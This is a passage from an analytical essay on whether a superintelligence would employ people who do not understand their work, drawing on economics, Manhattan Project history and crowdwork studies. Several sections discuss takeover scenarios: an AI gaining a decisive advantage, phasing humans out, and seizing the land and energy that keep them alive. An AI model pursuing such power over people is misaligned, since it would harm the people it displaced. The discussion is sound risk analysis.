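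So following rules, even rules that produce something brilliant, need not take any insight. But the prospects of being employed to do this are less encouraging, because a laptop performs at least a billion simple operations a second, which would take a person about 32 years at one a second. Turing made the steps so simple to show that a machine could take them over, and few kinds of work seem better suited to machines.

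### Turning a goal into instructions

Simon's secretary doesn't need to know what the letter is for because her employer has already decided to send it. In Hayek's example, somebody knows what the tin is for and has worked out how much to bid. Whoever writes the table of rules for Turing's human computer has to understand the calculation. The workers can work without knowing the purpose only because someone else has turned it into an order, a price or a rule.

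A superintelligence would probably be very good at instructing people, though good instructions still take effort to produce. Wernerfelt cites a study of 56 foremen in a car plant, who turned to a new issue every 48 seconds on average. He estimates from it that a typical worker received a new order about every half hour, even though these workers already knew what a car was. Wartime governments managed something harder when they ran large projects without telling workers what they were making, but those projects had plenty of supervisors.

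Some clear goals cannot be turned into rules that work in every case. Turing's paper also proves that no fixed procedure can decide, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable. That limit applies to machines as much as to people, so it gives a superintelligence no reason to prefer machines. But it means that even a superintelligence sometimes cannot divide a job into simple steps.

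More often, the instructions exist but have gaps, as the cleaner's did when the sack of rice split. Employees who want to cause trouble without striking sometimes do exactly what the rules require and no more, and the work soon slows down. In *Organizations and Markets*, Simon (1991) himself asked why people whose contract only requires them to accept orders often show initiative and do more than the minimum. Part of the answer must be that, unlike the lichen collectors, they usually have some idea what the work is for.

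## The case that machines would be chosen whatever humans understood

A worker can understand a job perfectly and still lose it to something cheaper. One reply to Grace's essay treats this as the real reason why a superintelligence would not trade with people. According to the reply, trade with ant colonies would work if, and only if, four conditions held:

1. Humans could communicate with the colonies cheaply.
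2. The colonies kept their bargains.
3. Humans could find some useful class of tasks that colonies would do reliably. (The colonies probably couldn't work this out for themselves.)
4. Humans could not make a technology that did the same work with fewer resources. Engineering ants that ate less and settled for a smaller share of the gains would count as such a technology.

The disputes about language, promises and understanding concern the first three conditions. The commenter thinks the fourth is the one that fails between humans and a superintelligence, because some technology could use fewer resources to do anything a human does.

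The commenter's example comes from *The Matrix*, a film in which machines keep humans as a source of electrical power. In an alternative version, the machines might pay people to pedal generator bikes. They could explain the job, and some people would promise to do it and keep pedalling. The scheme would still make no sense, because pedalling is a poor way to generate electricity. A fairly fit person can keep up about 100 watts, so an eight-hour shift produces 0.8 kilowatt-hours, an amount of electricity that costs an American household about 15 cents. The rider also burns roughly four times as much food energy as reaches the pedals.

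This example is much more lopsided than most jobs would be. People make terrible generators, but they are quite good at finding a leak under a sink, and the commenter gives no argument that a machine must be cheaper there too. One reason to expect it is that feeding a human takes a lot of sunlight. A human body runs on about 100 watts, but crops typically store about 1% of the sunlight that reaches them, whereas a solar panel turns about 20% into electricity. The sunlight that feeds one person could therefore power a machine that draws 2,000 watts and doesn't need to sleep, though somebody would still have to design and build it.

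The remark about engineered ants led another reader to doubt that most humans would have much to sell. The reader thought the most diligent, compliant or fearful 1% might make good trading partners, but that this would still be a catastrophe for everyone else.

### Adding a human to a better machine

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, AI researchers who expect that a superintelligence would kill everyone, defend the same view in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that happy, healthy, free people are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and that people would just slow a superintelligence down in building a power plant or designing an experiment. As examples from existing AI, they say that a human and a chess engine together play better than a human but worse than the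 engine alone, and that doctors who use AI to make diagnoses often do worse than the AI alone.

Adding a human to a chess program used to help. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, teams of humans and programs beat both the best humans and the best programs, as Shoresh (2024) recounts in *Modeling the Centaur*. The programs were already superhuman, but players reported that they could tell where their own judgement was better. Engines have since become far stronger. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, describes a shifting boundary between decisions where adding a human helps and those where the stronger partner does at least as well alone.

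Correspondence chess is a good test of whether humans still add anything to engines, because players have days to think about a move and may consult engines. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* is by a player who won a North American tournament in 1996, when engines were too weak to matter much. It describes the game of those years as exciting and competitive, and presents what engines have done to it since as a warning to other disciplines. So Yudkowsky and Soares are probably right that people no longer help the best engines. Their word "worse" is a little too strong, because a human who always plays the engine's move does exactly as well as the engine.

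Shoresh found that human-like moves could still be useful. He simulated a team made of Leela, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, and Maia, a program that imitates human players, and used a method for choosing whose move to play. The simulations showed that the pair had high potential to do better than either partner alone. Because Maia is software, this is stronger evidence for the value of human-like moves than for the value of human players. Shoresh also trained a network to recognise which partner had the advantage, and it did this better than a chess expert despite having no built-in chess expertise.

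The evidence on diagnosis is more mixed than that on chess, but most of it supports the same conclusion. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians had an hour for up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who didn't have it.

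In later trials, AI helped doctors more, but usually not enough for them to match the AI alone. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial of 70 clinicians in which the clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two. Clinicians were right 85% of the time if the AI went first and 82% if it went second, compared with 75% using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the assisted clinicians was not statistically significant. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a trial of patient-care decisions in which physicians using GPT-4 scored better and took longer, but did not clearly outdo GPT-4 alone. *RareLens* (2026) found a much wider gap between the AI and the doctors it assisted for rare diseases. The model handled 21.3% of cases successfully from start to finish, compared with 10.0% for physicians using it and 0.8% for unaided physicians.

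*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) draws on a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. Human-AI teams beat the human working alone by 0.46 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) when the human was the better partner, but fell 0.54 standard deviations short of the AI working alone when the AI was better. Someone who knows less than their partner can make the result worse by overruling good advice.

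This need not happen to a human working for a superintelligence, which could listen to the human and keep the final decision for itself. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) gives some reason to think it might gain by listening. Physicians in the study left out many good recommendations that the AI had given them. If they had added all of these to their plans, the plans would have scored higher than both the physicians' actual answers and the AI's, because the humans and the AI made different mistakes.

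Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even if different perspectives help a superintelligence, it could design AI minds that differ from one another far more than humans do and take less energy to run. The claim is plausible, but none of these experiments tests it, because nobody has yet built such a range of minds. The experiments also concern people who give advice, whereas physical work, such as carrying a crate upstairs, doesn't require improving on anyone's judgement.

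### Comparative advantage

Being worse at everything need not put anyone out of work, an idea that the economist David Ricardo formalised in 1817 and that is known as comparative advantage. In Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage*, a master weaver is better than her apprentice at every task but leaves him to wind the bobbins, because winding them herself would take time away from weaving. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, illustrates the idea with two imaginary countries. Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. If each makes 30 hot dogs and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, each country still ends up with 30 of both, but Freedonia works only 25 hours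 and Sylvania 45.

Freedonia saves one hour in 26, so an hour spent haggling or checking the hot dogs would cancel its gain. Supervision can therefore make a trade pointless even when comparative advantage favours it.

Yudkowsky himself objects that Ricardo's law compares trading with being left alone, and a powerful country has other options. It might gain more by taking Sylvania's land than by buying hot dogs from its people. The arithmetic also assumes that the Sylvanians survive whatever they earn. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but it was not always profitable to feed them enough to live on.

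He makes the same point about sunlight. If a superintelligence surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would lose about 4.5 ten-billionths of its energy by leaving a gap for light to reach Earth, which is like a man with $170 billion losing about $77. Even so, people could get that gap through trade only by producing something the superintelligence valued more than whatever it could make with the same sunlight. Yudkowsky thinks it would be rather odd if they could.

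Similarly, *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that the market wage for human work might not cover what people need. *AGI will not make labor worthless* makes a more optimistic case. It argues that humans and AI systems are far from perfect substitutes and that people could become more productive by specialising, but it concedes that this is not a mathematical deduction and that higher wages are not guaranteed. It also argues that humans will own the AI systems and spend the proceeds on things that other humans can produce, which would not apply to a superintelligence that kept the proceeds for itself.

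Thompson (2025) disputes that taking everything would be the most profitable course. In his economic model, a selfish superintelligence holds back under surprisingly weak conditions. If people can flee to a rival system, competition restrains it. If one system rules everybody, it has a stake in what they produce, much as a king who lives on taxes wants good harvests. Even a system with no long-term stake has a reason to pay for what it wants, because people can withhold future output. This is a serious answer to the claim that the strong always steal, but it assumes that human output is worth having. If machines could produce more from the same resources, a superintelligence would have much less reason to look after people.

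### What understanding is worth

Whether a worker's understanding affects who gets a job depends on how much a machine would cost. As an invented example, suppose a day's work is worth $200 to a superintelligence and a human worker earns $100. If the worker understands the job poorly, supervision costs $40 and the expected damage from mistakes is $50, which leaves the superintelligence with $10. If the worker understands it well, supervision and expected damage cost $5 each, which leaves $90. A machine that did the same work for $150 a day, including repairs and mistakes, would leave $50, so the superintelligence would prefer it only to the worker with poor understanding. A machine that did it for $90 would leave $110, so the superintelligence would choose it however well the worker understood the job.

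| Machine available | Employer's gain from the machine | Choice if the human understands poorly (gain of $10) | Choice if the human understands well (gain of $90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One costing $150 a day | $50 | Machine | Human |
| One costing $90 a day | $110 | Machine | Machine |
| None | None | Human | Human |

At these wages, the worker's understanding determines whether they get the job only when the machine costs $150. If there is no machine, even a worker who understands poorly is worth hiring. If the machine costs $90, even a worker who understands perfectly, and so needs no supervision and does no damage, would lose the job because hiring them would leave the employer with only $100.

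The worker might keep the job by accepting lower pay. An employer would pay at most the cost of the machine minus the cost of the worker's supervision and damage. Against the $90 machine, a worker who understands the job well could keep it at any wage below $80, while one who understands it poorly would have to work for nothing just to match the machine. Understanding therefore still helps when machines are cheap, but only until the wage falls below what the worker needs to live. If food and shelter cost $60 a day, the worker with poor understanding can no longer make a living once machines cost less than $150, and the worker with good understanding can no longer do so once they cost less than $70.

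Comparative advantage affects the cost of using a machine. If machines are scarce and each could earn $250 a day after expenses on other work, using one here would mean giving up $250 to do a job worth $200, so the human would keep the job. If the superintelligence can build another machine whenever it has another job, it gives up no other work and the cost stays at $90. Ricardo's argument for human employment is therefore strongest while machines are scarce. In the long run, the number of machines may depend mainly on the supply of land and energy, which people also need.

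### Whether the machines would be ready

Grace points out that even if AI systems eventually do everything humans do, they could become very powerful first. If humans were like the ants in her essay, they might keep some niche uses for a while. The reader dust_to_must, who compared ants with trained dogs, described one way this could happen. An AI might gain a decisive advantage over humanity through great skill in one field before it could cheaply replace most human labour. It would then no longer need human consent, but it would still need human labour. Robots can already do some of that work, but an AI that needed millions of them would have to wait for factories to build them.

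Bensinger doubts there would be such a period, since he doesn't expect AI ever to be strong enough to take control but too weak to gain from phasing humans out. Someone replied that AI currently depends on humans for everything, and that they hadn't yet heard how it would end that dependence. Grace's point seems right, since designing a cheap machine is different from having one, and a superintelligence could use people while the machines were being built. But nobody in the exchange showed how long building them would take, and a system that was very good at engineering would have strong reason to speed it up.

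A temporary job would be more valuable if people could use it to bargain for something permanent. One reader imagined humans trading what an AI needed early on for a promise of 0.000001% of the universe later. Even that share would be enormous, but people would have to be able to verify the promise, because the AI would owe them the share only after it had stopped needing them.

### Susskind's three limits

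The economist Daniel Susskind asks what paid work would remain if machines could do every economically useful task more productively than people. He identifies three limits on automation. The first is comparative advantage. The second is that people sometimes prefer a human to do the work. Visitors to the Sistine Chapel admire the ceiling partly because a man painted it, and a dying person may want company from someone who can feel their suffering as well as recognise it. The third is moral, since many people believe a human ought to decide on a prison sentence or the use of a weapon, even if a machine would decide better.

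Susskind thinks each limit has weaknesses even in a world run by humans. Comparative advantage may leave people too little work to live on. Tastes can change, and a machine might become so much better than a human doctor that few patients would still insist on the human. Moral objections would hold up better if they didn't depend on results, but people would still find them harder to maintain as the machines improved.

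Of the three limits, only comparative advantage would directly apply to a superintelligence that did not share human preferences. Whatever its goals, it would have a reason to use human labour if its machines were scarce and it couldn't gain more by taking the resources that kept the workers alive. The other two limits depend on what people like and believe. Chess remained popular after engines became unbeatable because human spectators wanted to watch humans play. A superintelligence that didn't care who painted a ceiling would have no reason of its own to hire a human painter.

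A superintelligence might still hire people because other people cared whether a human did the work. If patients wanted human nurses and could pay for them, a superintelligence that wanted their money might employ nurses. Laws that require a human to do a task could create jobs in the same way. These jobs would last only while the superintelligence needed the patients' money or had to obey the laws, so a system that had taken control of both could eliminate them.

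A superintelligence might also share some human preferences. One reader suggested that an AI trained on human writing could develop a sentimental taste for "authentic" human goods and services. Nothing rules this out, but Yudkowsky and Soares warn against starting from a future that people would like and then inventing reasons why an AI would want it too. The reader also recognized that the taste would have to be for human work in particular, since an AI that merely liked having humans around might keep them like animals in a zoo, without needing them to do any work.

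## How people work when they do not know what the work is for

There is plenty of evidence about how people work when an employer tells them very little. Much of it comes from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War and hid its purpose from most of the people who worked on it. Some workers who knew almost nothing did better than experts, while others handled uranium in ways that could have killed people nearby.

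### The uranium separators at Oak Ridge

The first bomb dropped on Japan needed uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. The rest is nearly all uranium-238, which is chemically the same but about 1% heavier. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the Manhattan Project separated the two with machines called calutrons. A calutron gave uranium atoms an electric charge and sent them through a magnetic field. The field bent the paths of the lighter atoms slightly more sharply, so they landed in a separate collector. The separation worked only while the beam stayed in adjustment, so somebody had to watch it constantly.

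About 10,000 young women monitored 1,152 calutrons, according to the National Park Service's *The Calutron Girls*. Many had just left high school, and their training took three weeks. Moore's National Archives article, also titled *The Calutron Girls*, describes an operator sitting on a wooden stool for eight hours, turning knobs to keep a needle within a narrow range. The knobs had letters on them. The women learned that raising the M and G voltages would get them the Q and R they wanted, but nobody told them what the letters stood for. They understood the instructions and the test of success, but they knew only that the work would help win the war. Asking questions was risky, and several women remembered inquisitive colleagues who suddenly stopped coming to work.

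Ernest Lawrence, the physicist who invented the calutron, wanted scientists to run the machines and accepted the women reluctantly because there weren't enough scientists. Kenneth Nichols, an army officer on the project, later compared the production figures and told Lawrence that the women were getting more uranium than Lawrence's team. Lawrence replied that his men were experimenting with improvements. The two groups raced for a week, and the women won.

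The scientists seem to have lost to the women because they couldn't leave the machines alone. Lantero (2018) writes in *Five Fast Facts About the "Calutron Girls"* that the scientists worried about what had gone wrong and constantly fiddled with the dials, whereas the women just told a supervisor when there was a problem. Nichols recalled that the scientists investigated even minor movements on the dials at length. Most of those movements probably meant nothing, and the time spent explaining them didn't produce any uranium.

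Sticking to the job helped the women, but a scientist under orders to do the same might have matched them, so the result doesn't show that ignorance made them better operators. A week is also too short for curiosity to pay off. Lawrence's scientists ran each new unit to get rid of its faults before handing it over, so the women's output depended partly on earlier investigations. If nobody at Oak Ridge had understood calutrons, the women would have had no one to call when a needle wouldn't settle. Still, the case supports the view that people can do useful work with little understanding, because a superintelligence could presumably be the supervisor they call.

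A few operators knew a little more. Wynona Butner, who had some training in chemistry, guessed that the product was near the bottom of the periodic table. Willie Baker heard that they were building a bomb, but had no idea what an atomic bomb was. Neither could use this knowledge in her work.

The secrecy also had a drawback that the production figures don't measure. The women did not learn what they were making until the bomb fell on Hiroshima. Ruth Huddleston, one of the operators, was glad that the war would end but disliked having had a part in killing so many people. Simon's model of employment assumes that workers can tell which orders they would want to rule out. Huddleston could not, because she learned what her orders were for only after carrying them out.

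### A room of people doing one operation each

At Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the project designed the bombs, the physicists needed far more arithmetic than they could do themselves, so they set up a room of human computers with mechanical desk calculators. The first computers were mostly scientists' wives. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, explains how Mary Frankel set up the problems on paper. Her sheet for averaging two numbers had separate rows for finding the first number, finding the second, adding them and dividing by two, with a space for each result. Turing's imaginary computer had worked in much the same way.

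In March 1944 the physicists at Los Alamos wanted to test a long calculation meant for IBM punched-card machines that hadn't arrived yet. They gave each woman a single operation, such as adding or cubing, and the women passed their results along on index cards. The physicist Richard Feynman recalls in his memoir *Los Alamos From Below* that this was far faster than having each person do every step, and that it matched the speed predicted for the machines.

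When the machines came, Feynman arranged a race between them and the women. The two sides nearly tied for two days, according to Lewis (2021) in *Trinity by the Numbers*, but the women kept up only on the first day, according to the Department of Energy's *Computers*. Then the women got tired, and the machines, which could run for three shifts, pulled ahead.

So the women lost through fatigue, and a better grasp of the calculation wouldn't have helped. Nobody told them what it was for, then or later. But they had advantages that a superintelligence's workers might lack. Many of the early ones had degrees in mathematics or science, and those married to physicists may have guessed a good deal about its purpose. Their supervisors also told them how many digits each calculation needed, checked results partway through and had the more important calculations done twice.

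The women who worked as human computers were still needed alongside the machines. Whenever a simulated shock wave reached the boundary between two materials, the arithmetic became too complicated for the machines, so the operators passed the numbers to the women and took them back once the wave had crossed.

### The soldiers on the IBM machines

Most of the people running the punched-card machines were young soldiers the army had picked for their technical ability. Feynman recalls that nobody told them anything. They punched holes for numbers that meant nothing to them and finished three problems in nine months. After he took over the group, he got permission to lecture them on what they were calculating. They learned, for instance, that a higher pressure meant a bomb would release more energy. In the next three months they finished nine problems, working at night without supervision and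 inventing several of the group's programs.

Feynman's account is weaker evidence than it sounds that workers need to know the purpose of their work. By his figures, the group became nine times as fast. The historians' figures imply a smaller increase, from about one problem a month to three. Lewis counts eight problems by the end of 1944, not Feynman's three, and Archer counts twelve from April to July 1945.

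Several other things had also changed. Stanley Frankel, who designed and first ran the system, had become so fascinated by the machines that he stopped supervising anyone and spent his time getting one of them to print a table of arctangents, which the laboratory already had. He also reportedly got on badly with the soldiers, while Feynman, who replaced him in January 1945, got on well with them. Faster multiplying machines, some of which could also divide, had come into use in November 1944. The crews also started running two or three problems at once, using a different colour of card for each, so that machines no longer stood idle while one deck went round. Archer credits running problems at the same time with a major part of the speed-up.

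The timing counts against two of these explanations. Archer thinks Feynman gave his lecture around March 1945, a month in which the group finished no problems. By then the faster machines had been running for about four months and Frankel had been gone for about two. Neither change had been enough on its own, although a new supervisor may need time to sort out a mess.

It is harder to tell whether the coloured cards were a benefit of the lecture. Lewis says the soldiers thought of them afterwards, which would mean they were. The Department of Energy credits Feynman, who might have had the idea regardless of what the soldiers knew. The lecture probably helped, but nobody can say by how much.

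What the soldiers did next is more persuasive. Shortly before the first bomb test in July 1945, the physicists wanted one problem solved in about a month, much faster than usual. Feynman told the group to drop everything else. Each pass of a deck of cards through the machines moved the simulated explosion forward by one small time step. Normally, when someone found a mistake, the group went back and repeated every step since. But the soldiers noticed that a mistake on one card affected only the nearby cards on the next pass, and a few more on the pass after that. So they kept running the full deck of 50 cards, mistake included, while they ran a corrected deck of about ten cards from the affected part. The small deck moved faster, and when it caught up, they put its figures into the full deck.

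Feynman had been away for three days because his wife had died. When he came back, the crew were running white, blue and yellow cards, and he objected that they were supposed to be doing only one problem. They told him to get out and wait for an explanation. All the decks belonged to the same problem, and the crew finished it on time. They had invented a method, judged it safe and started using it before Feynman, their supervisor, had heard of it. To do this they needed to know how the steps of the calculation were connected and that the answer was urgent, but not much about nuclear physics.

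### Uranium in water

In Feynman's other story about secrecy, the staff at Oak Ridge kept failing to measure how much uranium-235 their samples contained, even though Los Alamos had sent instructions, so the physicist Emilio Segrè went to see what they were doing. He passed workers wheeling a tank of uranium nitrate dissolved in water and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They said they would, and he asked if it wouldn't explode.

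The army knew how much uranium-235 a bomb needed, which Feynman remembers as 20 kilograms or so, and knew that the plant would never hold that much, so it saw no danger. But a chain reaction depends on neutrons, particles that split uranium atoms and release more neutrons. Water slows neutrons down, and slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235. In water, by Feynman's account, the dangerous amount is less than a tenth of what a bomb needs, and perhaps a hundredth. Collecting that much in one place would cause a burst of radiation that could kill people nearby. The army's reasoning was correct only for dry uranium, and nobody at the plant knew enough to notice that it didn't apply to a tank of solution.

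Los Alamos calculated safe amounts and sent Feynman to explain them. He found that things were worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had seen boxes of uranium stacked in one room but missed the boxes on the other side of the wall. Neutrons can pass through walls, so even a strict limit on boxes per room might not have made the plant safe.

An officer then told Feynman that the colonel wanted him to give the staff the rules without explaining neutrons. Feynman refused. He said people couldn't obey the rules unless they understood how things worked, and that Los Alamos would not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety. The colonel thought for five minutes and gave in. After the lecture, the staff set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the plant.

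Taken literally, Feynman's claim is too strong, since thousands of women in the same town were following rules they didn't understand. But a needle has one correct range, whereas uranium can build up in any vat, pipe or stack of boxes, including ones added after the rules are written. Feynman was also speaking to managers and engineers, who decided how everyone else would work. His story shows that someone at the plant had to understand neutrons, not that everyone did. The physics is right, but the story is Feynman's own account of his success.

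He tells a sequel that suggests the opposite. When the engineers had drawn up plans for a new plant, they asked him to inspect them. He couldn't read the blueprints, and he wasn't sure whether a square with a cross in it was a valve or a window. Too embarrassed to ask, he put his finger on one and said, "What happens if this valve gets stuck?" The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and told him he was right. He had found a real flaw without knowing what he was pointing at, but his question was useful only because the engineers understood the plant well enough to answer it.

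### What a stated purpose does for effort

Telling people what their work is for may make them try harder and help them see better ways to do it. Feynman's soldiers seem to have done both. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (Chandler and Kapelner, 2012) came closer to isolating the effect on effort by using a job in which knowing the purpose could hardly improve anyone's method.

The researchers hired 2,471 people in the United States and India through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks. The workers didn't know they were in an experiment. Their job was to click on the exact centre of each of 90 cells in a medical image, which took about five minutes. The first image paid 10 cents, the next 9 cents and so on down to 2 cents, and people could stop whenever they liked.

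Chandler and Kapelner randomly assigned workers to three groups. They thanked the first group and said the work was marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. They told the second group only to mark "objects of interest". The third group got the same instructions as the second, plus a warning that nobody would keep their work.

| | Told it would help researchers | Told nothing about the purpose | Told the work would be discarded |
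|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled at least one image | 80.6% | 76.2% | 72.3% |
| Labelled five or more images | 45.6% | 37.1% | 34.3% |
| Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | 67.6% | 65.1% | 61.4% |
| Average hourly pay | $1.34 | $1.41 | $1.49 |

Hearing the purpose made people do more work, but it didn't make the work significantly more accurate. This makes sense, because everyone had watched a video on how to mark the cells and passed a quiz about it, so they all knew what counted as good work. People who expected their work to be thrown away were less accurate, presumably because they saw no reason to be careful. Even so, about a third of them labelled five or more images, and the first five paid 40 cents in total.

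The experiment doesn't measure the effect of purpose alone, since the first group also got thanks. On the other hand, some people in the second group guessed what the objects were, which would have made the effect look smaller. The task was also a short one on a website, and someone who will click on unexplained dots for half an hour may not do it for a whole career.

### Ten minutes each

Marking cells is easy to divide among strangers. In late 2018 the research group Ought tested something much harder, whether people could solve difficult intellectual problems in small pieces without each person having to grasp the whole. It recruited 103 programmers to solve mathematical puzzles in relay, such as finding how many ways 100 can be written as a sum of at least two positive integers. The first player read the puzzle and spent ten minutes on notes and code. Then a second player, who had seen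 none of this, took over for ten minutes, and so on until somebody got the answer.

The players started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. Ought thought one player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for each puzzle. The relay teams averaged 72 minutes per puzzle, so they used about as much time as a lone player would have but solved only a tenth of the puzzles. The comparison is rough because Ought had no control group, the players had little practice, and many puzzles got only a few turns.

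Players spent much of their time reading. One player described opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes to read it. That player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which required no knowledge of the wider puzzle. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on the same puzzle one after another without anyone fixing a faulty line of code.

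*A Task-Interdependency Model of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work* (2023) identifies the time a worker must spend on context as the bottleneck in dividing up complex work. As an invented example, suppose a puzzle takes 60 minutes to solve once a person has caught up on it, and catching up takes 5 minutes. One person working alone needs 65 minutes. A relay of people working 10 minutes each gets 5 useful minutes from each turn, so it needs 12 turns, or two hours. If catching up takes 8 minutes, the person working alone needs 68 minutes and the relay needs five hours. If it takes 10 minutes, the relay never finishes because each person's whole turn is spent catching up.

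The women with the desk calculators also did tiny pieces of a problem they couldn't see, and they did very well. The difference is that somebody had already worked out the whole calculation and written their sheets. The relay players had to divide up the puzzle while they were solving it.

### Work that changes along the way

Even a good plan may have to change once work has begun. *Mechanical Novel* (2016), a paper on getting crowds of strangers to write fiction together, mentions crowds that have captioned a speech one snippet at a time and drawn a music video one frame at a time. Dividing work this way can be faster or more accurate than having one person do it all, but it breaks down when a change in one part requires changes elsewhere. If one writer kills a character in chapter two, another has to take her out of chapter nine, and a writer who has seen only chapter nine won't know to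 do that.

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, studied this problem in web development, which also involves many parts that affect one another. They followed 22 workers in six online teams, each with a fixed sequence of steps. The sequence helped the workers coordinate, but it often stopped them from changing the plan when it turned out to be wrong. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues write that such workflows suit only goals simple enough for someone to lay out the whole path in advance. They instead gave online workers roles, teams and a hierarchy, so that the workers could revise the plan as they went.

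This is good evidence against fixed instructions, but weaker evidence against uninformed workers. A superintelligence could watch the work and send new instructions every minute, as some software already does for novices. Workers would then need to notice and report changes, at least where it had no sensors, but they would not have to redesign the plan.

A manager who can cut a job into pieces for people who know nothing about it can often give the job to software instead, which is a worry for anyone hoping to be employed. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) draws on 107 papers to show how designers can use methods from crowd work to organise a series of calls to a language model.

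### How much somebody has to know

Not knowing the purpose did little harm where the instruction was complete and the worker could recognise a good result. This was true of the needle at Oak Ridge, the arithmetic at Los Alamos and the dots on Mechanical Turk. Workers on Mechanical Turk did put in somewhat less effort, but an employer can restore effort by giving workers any purpose they care about, even if it is not the real one. The women at Oak Ridge, for example, worked hard because they were helping the soldiers overseas.

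A false or vague purpose would not have helped the soldiers with the coloured cards, who needed to know what the numbers meant before they could judge which shortcuts were safe. The staff at the uranium plant needed some of the reasons, in the sense used earlier. Even if they had known they were making a bomb, they could still have filled the tank, because the danger came from how neutrons behave in water.

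How quickly things can go wrong also matters. A straying needle means losing a few minutes' production, and a supervisor has time to walk over. A chain reaction in a tank leaves no time to call anyone, so somebody has to understand the danger before the tank is full. A superintelligence could provide that understanding if it designed the plant and watched every vat. Otherwise, its workers would need some understanding of the danger as well as a list of rules.

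All the managers in these cases were human, which probably saved them a great deal of explaining. Nobody had to tell a calutron operator to report a fire as well as a straying needle. Mary Frankel could guess which steps would confuse a tired person because she got tired too. A superintelligence might know more about human habits than any foreman does, but it couldn't assume that its workers' common sense would fit a workplace that no human had designed. The gap in knowledge was also fairly small at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge, where a lecture from Feynman could give the soldiers and engineers the facts they lacked.

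## Whether some ideas are beyond human reach

One lecture from Feynman gave the soldiers at Los Alamos most of the knowledge they had been missing. A superintelligence would presumably be a better teacher, but some of its purposes might depend on ideas that no human could learn. Lessons can fix ordinary ignorance, such as a tourist's inability to read Hungarian, but they wouldn't help here, just as they can't teach a dog long division. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether any ideas are beyond humans in this way, and chess players and mathematicians have recently supplied some evidence.

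### Davidson on untranslatable languages

The philosopher Donald Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, argued that we can make no sense of thinkers whose ideas are wholly foreign to ours. A conceptual scheme is a system of categories for understanding experience. Davidson ties schemes to languages, so people share a scheme if they can translate each other's languages. We could translate nothing in a language with a wholly foreign scheme, and he asks how anyone could then tell that it was a language.

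Davidson questions whether intermediaries could show us that there are ideas we can't understand. English speakers might understand Saturnian, and Saturnians might understand Plutonian, even if nobody could translate Plutonian into English. But we would have only the Saturnian's word that the Plutonian noises meant anything. If a Saturnian seemed to say he was translating something we couldn't understand, Davidson thinks we should start to wonder whether we had understood the Saturnian.

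Believers in foreign schemes therefore need a test for whether something is a language that doesn't rely on translation. Davidson finds two candidates in other philosophers' work. One is whether it organises the world or our experience of it. But people can organise only things that have parts. Someone can arrange the shoes and shirts in a closet, but would be baffled if told to organise the closet itself and leave its contents alone. If the foreign language organises the same things as ours, we can translate a good deal of it.

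A conceptual scheme might instead be a language that fits the evidence. Davidson argues that a theory that fits all possible evidence is simply a true theory, so a foreign scheme would have to be largely true but untranslatable. He applies the logician Alfred Tarski's test for a theory of truth, which requires the theory to yield, for every sentence in a language, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white." The second half of each statement translates the sentence quoted in the first. Davidson concludes that we don't understand what truth in a language would be apart from translation, so we can't make sense of a scheme that is "true but untranslatable."

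Davidson treats partial failures of translation more briefly. Suppose a friend with good eyesight watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl" (both are two-masted boats, with the rear mast in a different place). The friend probably uses the word differently rather than misjudging where the mast is. We can work this out only because we assume that he is right about most other things, including that there is a boat. Davidson thinks all interpretation works like this, so we can identify an odd belief or concept only against a large background of agreement.

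Davidson's argument is less reassuring about a superintelligence than it sounds. Any AI that hired people would speak their languages, so the main worry is about a handful of ideas rather than a total failure of translation. Those ideas might be the ones the AI cared about most. Davidson accepts that one language may have words with no match in another. He also says in passing that he will neglect asymmetries in translation, but pessimists expect such an asymmetry. A superintelligence might be able to express every human thought in its own terms, while people could express few of its thoughts in theirs. Some philosophers reject even Davidson's main conclusion. *In defence of a Dogma* (2004), for example, draws counterexamples from his own work and argues that his case rests on an equivocation.

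### Nagel's nine-year-olds

Davidson's argument concerns what people could ever be in a position to judge. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), the philosopher Thomas Nagel objects to drawing conclusions from this about what exists. He calls doing so a form of idealism, the view that reality depends in some way on minds. *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist* states the thesis Nagel attacks as the claim that, necessarily, if something exists, someone with roughly our mental capacities could conceive that it exists.

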